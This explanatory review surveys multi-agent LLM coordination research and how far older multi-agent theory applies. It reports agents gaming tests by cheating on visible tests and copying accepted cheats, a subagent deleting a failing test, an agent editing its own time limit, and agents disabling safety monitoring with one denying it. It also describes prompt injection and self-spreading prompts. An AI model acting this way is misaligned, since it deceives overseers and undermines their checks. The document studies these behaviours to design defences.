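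When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. He then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, with code that passed the tests marked "accepted". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. He traced most of this rise to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

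Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for about four-fifths of the sample. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude's advantage may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

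Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied an accepted cheat far more often than the same cheat with a different label or none. Agents can also learn a method from the record, since the cheat is the only code in it that passes every test. That would explain why they copied even cheats marked as rejected. The explanations could both be true. Vaid suggests testing a system that deletes rejected cheats from the record, which would remove the method as well as the example.

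An honest agent's warning worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if the system had marked it as accepted, despite both their instructions and the warning. The same model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

The habit carried over to a second problem that began with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on this problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so replacing the agent between tasks removed most of the effect.

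Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and left all submissions unlabelled. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem.

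Earlier multi-agent researchers studied agents that broke rules because they were badly designed or because they gained by it. Hogg and Huberman used rewards to spread successful strategies through a population, and a faulty reward could have spread a cheating strategy too. But their agents had no written instructions that a neighbour's example could outweigh. The older work did not foresee agents copying a neighbour against their instructions, and Vaid takes his explanation from research on how people follow a group's norms. His main recommendation is to mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. In the online shop, subagents should therefore not see one another's work marked as accepted when it has passed only the visible tests.

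### Permission that grows on the way down

An agent may also take a routine instruction as permission for more than the person meant. Suppose the shop's developer asks the orchestrator to get the tests passing by tonight, and the orchestrator tells the test subagent to do whatever that takes. The subagent then deletes the test that keeps failing, which the developer didn't intend but neither message ruled out.

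Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations. It means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. For an LLM agent, this includes almost anything that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. The risk is that in a long chain of delegation, each agent can pass on a slightly distorted order without asking what the person who started the chain wanted. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query ambiguous requests, but they also warn that people who receive too many queries will start approving them without thinking.

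Reid and colleagues describe a research agent, The AI Scientist, whose experiments had a time limit. When an experiment ran over, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

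Reid and colleagues advise organisations to control what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, as companies do when they let only certain employees approve large payments. Tomašev and colleagues apply this to chains of agents through privilege attenuation, where an agent passes on only the permissions a subtask requires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes something similar, because standard systems are designed for fixed users and permissions and do not suit agents that delegate to other agents. In the shop, the test subagent could be allowed to add tests but not change or delete existing ones. Ordinary code would then block the deletion, however the subagent interpreted its instructions.

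Permissions cannot prevent every failure. The page subagent must be able to edit the login code, so it can also remove the login check. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a job until somebody can verify each part, but this may be impossible if the fault lies in how the parts fit together.

Falcone and Castelfranchi had already described contractors that do more than the client asked, and users of the Friday agents could forbid particular actions outright. LLM agents have the same problem, and the same remedy applies as long as the designer can name the forbidden action in advance.

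### Orders hidden in a report

A stranger may also give the agent orders. In 1988 Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its permissions by someone who lacks them. LLM agents are especially vulnerable to this because instructions and data both reach the model as text, so an agent can mistake a sentence planted on a web page for a request.

Hostile text can also undermine the checks on an agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues describe a contractor that hides instructions in its result to manipulate the model that verifies the work. They also warn of self-spreading prompts, which make an agent do something harmful and then write the same prompt where other agents will read it. Limiting each agent's permissions reduces the damage but does not stop the agent from believing the text.

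Earlier work on trust dealt with lying witnesses and contractors that claimed skills they didn't have. A false bid in Smith's contract net could win a contract, but the manager could not take it as an order, because bids and instructions were different types of message. Multi-agent researchers therefore foresaw false statements but not statements that the receiver obeys as orders. Computer security researchers had anticipated part of the problem, and their remedy is to limit permissions.

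A designer can restore some of Smith's separation by allowing a subagent that reads untrusted pages to return only a number or a choice from a fixed list. A page could still make the subagent return the wrong answer, but that answer could not contain instructions for the orchestrator. The orchestrator would also lose the subagent's written explanation, which is often the reason for using an LLM.

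### Whose reputation?

Orchestrators might choose more reliable agents if they could consult records of past conduct. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed credentials for particular skills instead of a single score, which an agent could inflate by accepting only easy tasks. They also warn of Sybil attacks, an old way of manipulating ratings by creating many agents. These attacks are easier now that creating an agent takes little more than starting another copy of a model.

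It is less clear what such a record would describe. A subagent that exists for one task has no history, but a configuration (a particular model version with its instructions and tools) can build one quickly because many copies can work at the same time.

That history is a good guide only while the configuration stays the same. Reid and colleagues note that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and advise re-testing any agent that has received a software update. The old record may still provide a reasonable first estimate, but 100 results from the old version should carry less weight than 100 from the new one.

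In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna's conduct changed drastically without any update. Nobody could have predicted from a record of its work alone what it did after seeing an accepted cheat. Marsh based trust on similar past situations. For an LLM agent, the situation would have to include what the agent could see of other agents' work. If several agents share errors, treating nine of their reports as independent evidence could also greatly overstate what is known.

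Another option is to attach the record to the agent's owner. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a human owner gives an agent a digital authorisation that expires at a set time, and can revoke it sooner. For example, Alice might allow her agent to trade up to $50,000 during a certain period, and she remains accountable for what it does. Alice will still be around after the agent is gone and, unlike the agent, she has money and a reputation to lose.

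However, Alice's honesty is weak evidence that her newest agent can do the job. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish ability from willingness. Tests of the current configuration are evidence of ability, while the owner's record is evidence that somebody will honour the agent's promises or compensate others for its mistakes. Deciding whom to trust is still a problem with LLM agents, but individual reputations do not work for short-lived subagents.

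## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over how much of the old work applies

An individual reputation is little use for a subagent that exists for only one task, but an old rule for picking up forks in the dining philosophers problem still prevents deadlock. The older research therefore applies unevenly, and researchers disagree about how much developers of LLM agents should take from it. Some want developers to use its methods. Others argue that LLM agents break the assumptions behind those methods, or expect better models to make most of them unnecessary.

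### The case for using the older work

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on groups of LLM agents borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but neglects that field's results. Michael Wooldridge, a co-author, had helped write the field's 1998 definition of an agent. The paper accepts that LLM agents respond to changes and take the initiative, but makes four criticisms of the research on them.

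One charge about social behaviour is that developers mostly train LLMs to answer users rather than to work or compete with other agents. A prompt gives each model a role, and an orchestrator or fixed workflow makes the models cooperate. Several of these systems do little more than take a majority vote of the models' answers.

Another concerns the environment, which is whatever the agents can perceive and change. Earlier researchers described an environment without assuming much about the agents in it. La Malfa and colleagues looked at 112 papers on benchmarks and evaluation from 2023 to April 2025. The environments usually consisted of text, which suits LLMs, and were deterministic, so the same action always had the same effect. La Malfa and colleagues consider determinism unrealistic when the environment includes LLMs, whose responses vary.

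On coordination, they object that LLM agents rarely act asynchronously, each at its own pace. An asynchronous agent may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch. Older systems had standard ways to handle this, such as storing the data or asking the sender to wait. They found only 22 works that used or discussed asynchronous LLM agents and, for scale, mention a public list of more than 1,400 papers. They also object to agents communicating in ordinary language, because "a car is coming" can be either information or a warning.

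The last charge is about emergence, which is group behaviour that the members do not show alone. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned it, only a few defined a way to measure it. Most described the behaviour the researchers found most notable.

These counts show what researchers neglected, but not whether the older methods would have helped them. The 1,400 papers come from a separate list, so 22 in 1,400 is not a measured rate. The counts also stop in spring 2025, and Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default.

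Cursor's shared file is better evidence that the neglect did harm. Its agents held locks too long or wrote without them, and earlier researchers had a design for handling this problem. Bădică and colleagues describe the Agents and Artifacts model, in which a shared document is a program with its own operations, such as writing text or locking a section. The document can enforce the rules for simultaneous access, so the agents don't have to remember them.

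Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, makes a similar case but focuses on terminology. IBM, for example, illustrated "agentic AI" with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. He worries that people who learn only the new terms will miss decades of research and repeat its mistakes. He gives the same warning in a Spanish book chapter, *Agentic AI y Multiagentic* (2026).

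Botti concedes that LLMs add the important ability to break down arbitrary instructions into steps, whereas many older agents chose from a fixed library of plans. He also describes the older coordination problems as only "partially solved" by 2010.

One of his lessons is that agents from different makers need common standards. Bădică and colleagues agree that LLM agents lack them, but they call FIPA's earlier attempt to standardise agents a failure. Developers can learn from that history that standards matter, but they won't find one there that worked.

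### The older field's doubts about itself

A sceptic could object that the older systems were mostly small, simulated and little used, so they left little proven technology to inherit. Researchers in the field said much the same at the time. In 1998, Wooldridge and Jennings wrote in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* that the evidence for the benefits of agents was "purely anecdotal". They knew of no agent system that developers could not have built just as easily by other means.

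Their list of pitfalls came from a decade of building such systems, and several apply to LLM agents:

- Developers mistake a prototype with a few agents for a system that is robust enough to use.
- They test all the agents on one computer and assume that the results will hold on a real network, which is far harder to build and debug.
- They forget that they are building distributed software and do not plan for deadlock or livelock.
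- They design systems in which one agent works while the rest sit idle. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which pass work between roles in a fixed order, are open to this criticism.
- They use too many agents. With more than about ten, Wooldridge and Jennings warned, the system's behaviour can become too complex to manage.

Wooldridge and Jennings recommended limiting which agents can talk to each other. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. If one agent is the orchestrator and the others communicate only through it, there are *n* − 1 channels, or 9 and 99. But Wooldridge and Jennings thought that central control was often impossible and usually undesirable, so they would probably not have chosen an orchestrator, which is today's most common design.

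A year later, Nwana and Ndumu of British Telecom were harsher in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*. They found hardly any multi-agent systems in use apart from work like ARCHON, which managed electricity transport. Sydney airport had tested an air-traffic system called OASIS, but the project ended, partly for political reasons and partly because of difficulties with older software. Nwana and Ndumu also accused their colleagues of reinventing the wheel and relabelling old concepts, and Botti made the same complaint about LLM researchers 26 years later.

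The objection is strongest against the older performance figures. Dellarocas and Klein's results on agent death, for example, came from a simulated network that never lost a message. The objection does not affect proofs, such as the proof that the coordinated attack problem has no solution, because they do not depend on any agent system having been built. A failure in a small simulation also shows that a mechanism can fail in that way, which is reason enough for a designer to check for it.

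Low adoption also had practical causes. Wooldridge and Jennings reported that almost every project they knew had spent much of its budget on basic infrastructure, such as message handling, because no widely used platform existed. Michael Luck, later a co-author of the 2025 critique, wrote in 1999 that large agent systems would be much harder to build without technology from other fields, such as CORBA, which connects programs on different machines. Developers of LLM agents can now choose from dozens of frameworks, so this obstacle has largely disappeared.

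Nwana and Ndumu also judged the parts of the field separately, and thought that researchers were tackling coordination adequately but neglecting the ontology problem, which is how agents come to agree on what their terms mean. LLMs have made that problem easier, because two agents can discuss an unfamiliar term without a shared dictionary, but they have not solved it, as the shop's two meanings of "closed account" show. Still, the older field was strongest in coordination, where LLM agents have the most trouble.

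### Assumptions that LLM agents break

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, gives the clearest argument against simply adopting the older methods. It names three properties of LLM agents that conflict with formal theories of coordination:

- An agent's output is partly random, so the same input can produce different actions.
- Messages have no formal type. The receiver can expect something close to the right format most of the time, but not every time.
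- The meaning of a message can drift as agents pass it on.

Randomness does most damage to methods that need every agent to obey. Suppose each of the shop's three subagents follows a locking rule 99% of the time and has 50 occasions to use it. If their lapses are independent, the chance that nobody breaks the rule during the run is

0.99<sup>150</sup> = 0.22.

A proof that the rule prevents deadlock would then cover only about a fifth of the runs. A run that breaks the rule once may not deadlock, but the proof can't guarantee that it won't. If a program enforces the rule, the proof covers every run. The same program can reject messages in the wrong format, which deals with much of the second property.

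Drift is harder to repair because a message's meaning can change even when its format is correct. Keeping the original wording of a promise helps only if agents go back and read it.

The argument also covers less of the earlier research than it first appears to. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov aimed it mainly at mathematical theories of how programs exchange messages, and they kept several parts of those theories, including rules about who may talk to whom and who decides. Much of the research on multi-agent systems never assumed that agents were reliable. Lesser and Corkill expected their vehicle-tracking stations to receive errors from one another, and Sandholm and Lesser expected companies to break contracts.

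Bădică and colleagues go further and describe coordination among LLM agents as arising from dialogue instead of a protocol. If one agent says it will summarise the meeting notes, another will understand that it should not do the same. The researchers call this extremely flexible but admit that it lacks formal guarantees and that experiments have not shown agents will reliably cooperate this way. CooperBench's results are discouraging, since agents in many failed runs acted as if their partner had said nothing.

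These authors still see a use for the older work. Bădică and colleagues expect future systems to combine explicit rules with the flexible reasoning of LLMs. Wang and colleagues, who survey both generations, see the newer systems as an extension of the classical ones, which they still consider essential for low-level control and theoretical guarantees.

### Will better models solve the problem?

The third view is that developers should put little effort into protocols. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by Ho and Denain, compares protocols to the instruction "think step by step", which users had to give models until training made it unnecessary. In 2025, Anthropic's research system still had hand-written roles for its subagents and a prompt that specified how many to create. Ho and Denain expected developers to need such instructions less as companies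 trained models to divide up work and resolve conflicts themselves.

They appealed to the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human insight. But they limited their forecast to the next year or two, and to agents from one provider or working for one user. They also accepted that groups of agents offer large gains only when the parts of a job need little shared context.

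Walden Yan of Cognition had a similar expectation for a different reason. According to *Cognition / Devin*, he thought agents would learn to coordinate as they got better at communicating with people. Coordination failures may also become rarer because developers stop using groups of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, though the 45% threshold in their earlier version of the argument rested on weak statistics.

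The 2026 evidence does not support the simplest version of this view, that coordination improves automatically with capability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a game where they were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping a teammate. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

To find out why, the researchers had a program take over one side of the agents' communication. For instance, if the program shares all the information and the group still does badly, withholding cannot be the reason. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the necessary skill. Both o3 models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

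*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that larger open models did not consistently coordinate better than smaller ones. However, parameter count is only a rough measure of capability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the stronger agents. Agents that had learned together by trial and error were also among the stronger ones, which supports Ho and Denain's emphasis on training. These agents had difficulty discovering long sequences of joint steps with few rewards along the way, and the stronger LLMs seemed to have a limited advantage there because of their general knowledge.

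*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared 11 models from seven companies working alone and in pairs. How much performance the models lost by working in pairs varied consistently with their capability and the type of task. But a simple change to the prompt repaired some failures, such as not asking a partner for information, which suggests that those failures did not come from an inability to reason about the task.

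*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from recorded failures, notes that written roles and procedures reduce faults in a system's design, but misalignment between agents persists. So far, both the model and the protocol matter. Whether training agents together will make protocols unnecessary remains largely untested.

La Malfa and colleagues also want developers to train LLMs to cooperate and compete. They disagree with Ho and Denain about whether designers will still need structured messages and explicit coordination after that training.

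### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these authors made forecasts as specific as those in the table, but their arguments suggest them. "Coordination loss" is how much worse a group performs than a single agent with the same information.

| Test | If the older work applies | If LLM agents break its assumptions | If better training is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, no added rules | Large loss | Large loss | Small loss |
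| Same model, old rule in its instructions | Much smaller loss | Unreliable improvement, worse in long runs | Little further change |
| Same model, code enforces the rule | Small loss | Fewer deadlocks, but misunderstandings remain | Little further change |

A suitable experiment would give groups of agents tasks like those in CooperBench and run all three tests on several models, including an older model, a newer one, and two copies of the newer one with equal amounts of extra training. One copy would train with other agents and the other alone. Without the copy trained alone, researchers could not tell whether any gain came from learning to cooperate or from more training.

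Tests that compare arrangements of agents must also give each arrangement the same information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that if one arrangement gives agents more tools or longer transcripts, it is impossible to tell whether better coordination or better information caused an improvement. In their own experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov controlled for this by keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same while Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 real events under five arrangements. Three of their five predictions about the kinds of error came out in the expected direction, but 100 events were too few to establish differences between pairs of arrangements.

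Liu and colleagues provide a suitable measure of the loss:

1 − (group's success rate / single agent's success rate).

By this measure, pairs of agents in the experiments lost 15% on the easiest level and 49% on the hardest. A ratio is useful because a stronger model may improve the group's results simply by being better at the task. The tasks must still be hard enough that the strongest model sometimes fails alone.

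Small samples would not settle the matter, because distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 independent runs in each condition by the usual statistical standards. CooperBench has enough tasks for this, though the runs would be expensive.

The agents should also work with partners they did not train with. Agents that learn together can develop habits that other agents don't share, so a pair that coordinates perfectly may fail when one of them is replaced by a model from another company.
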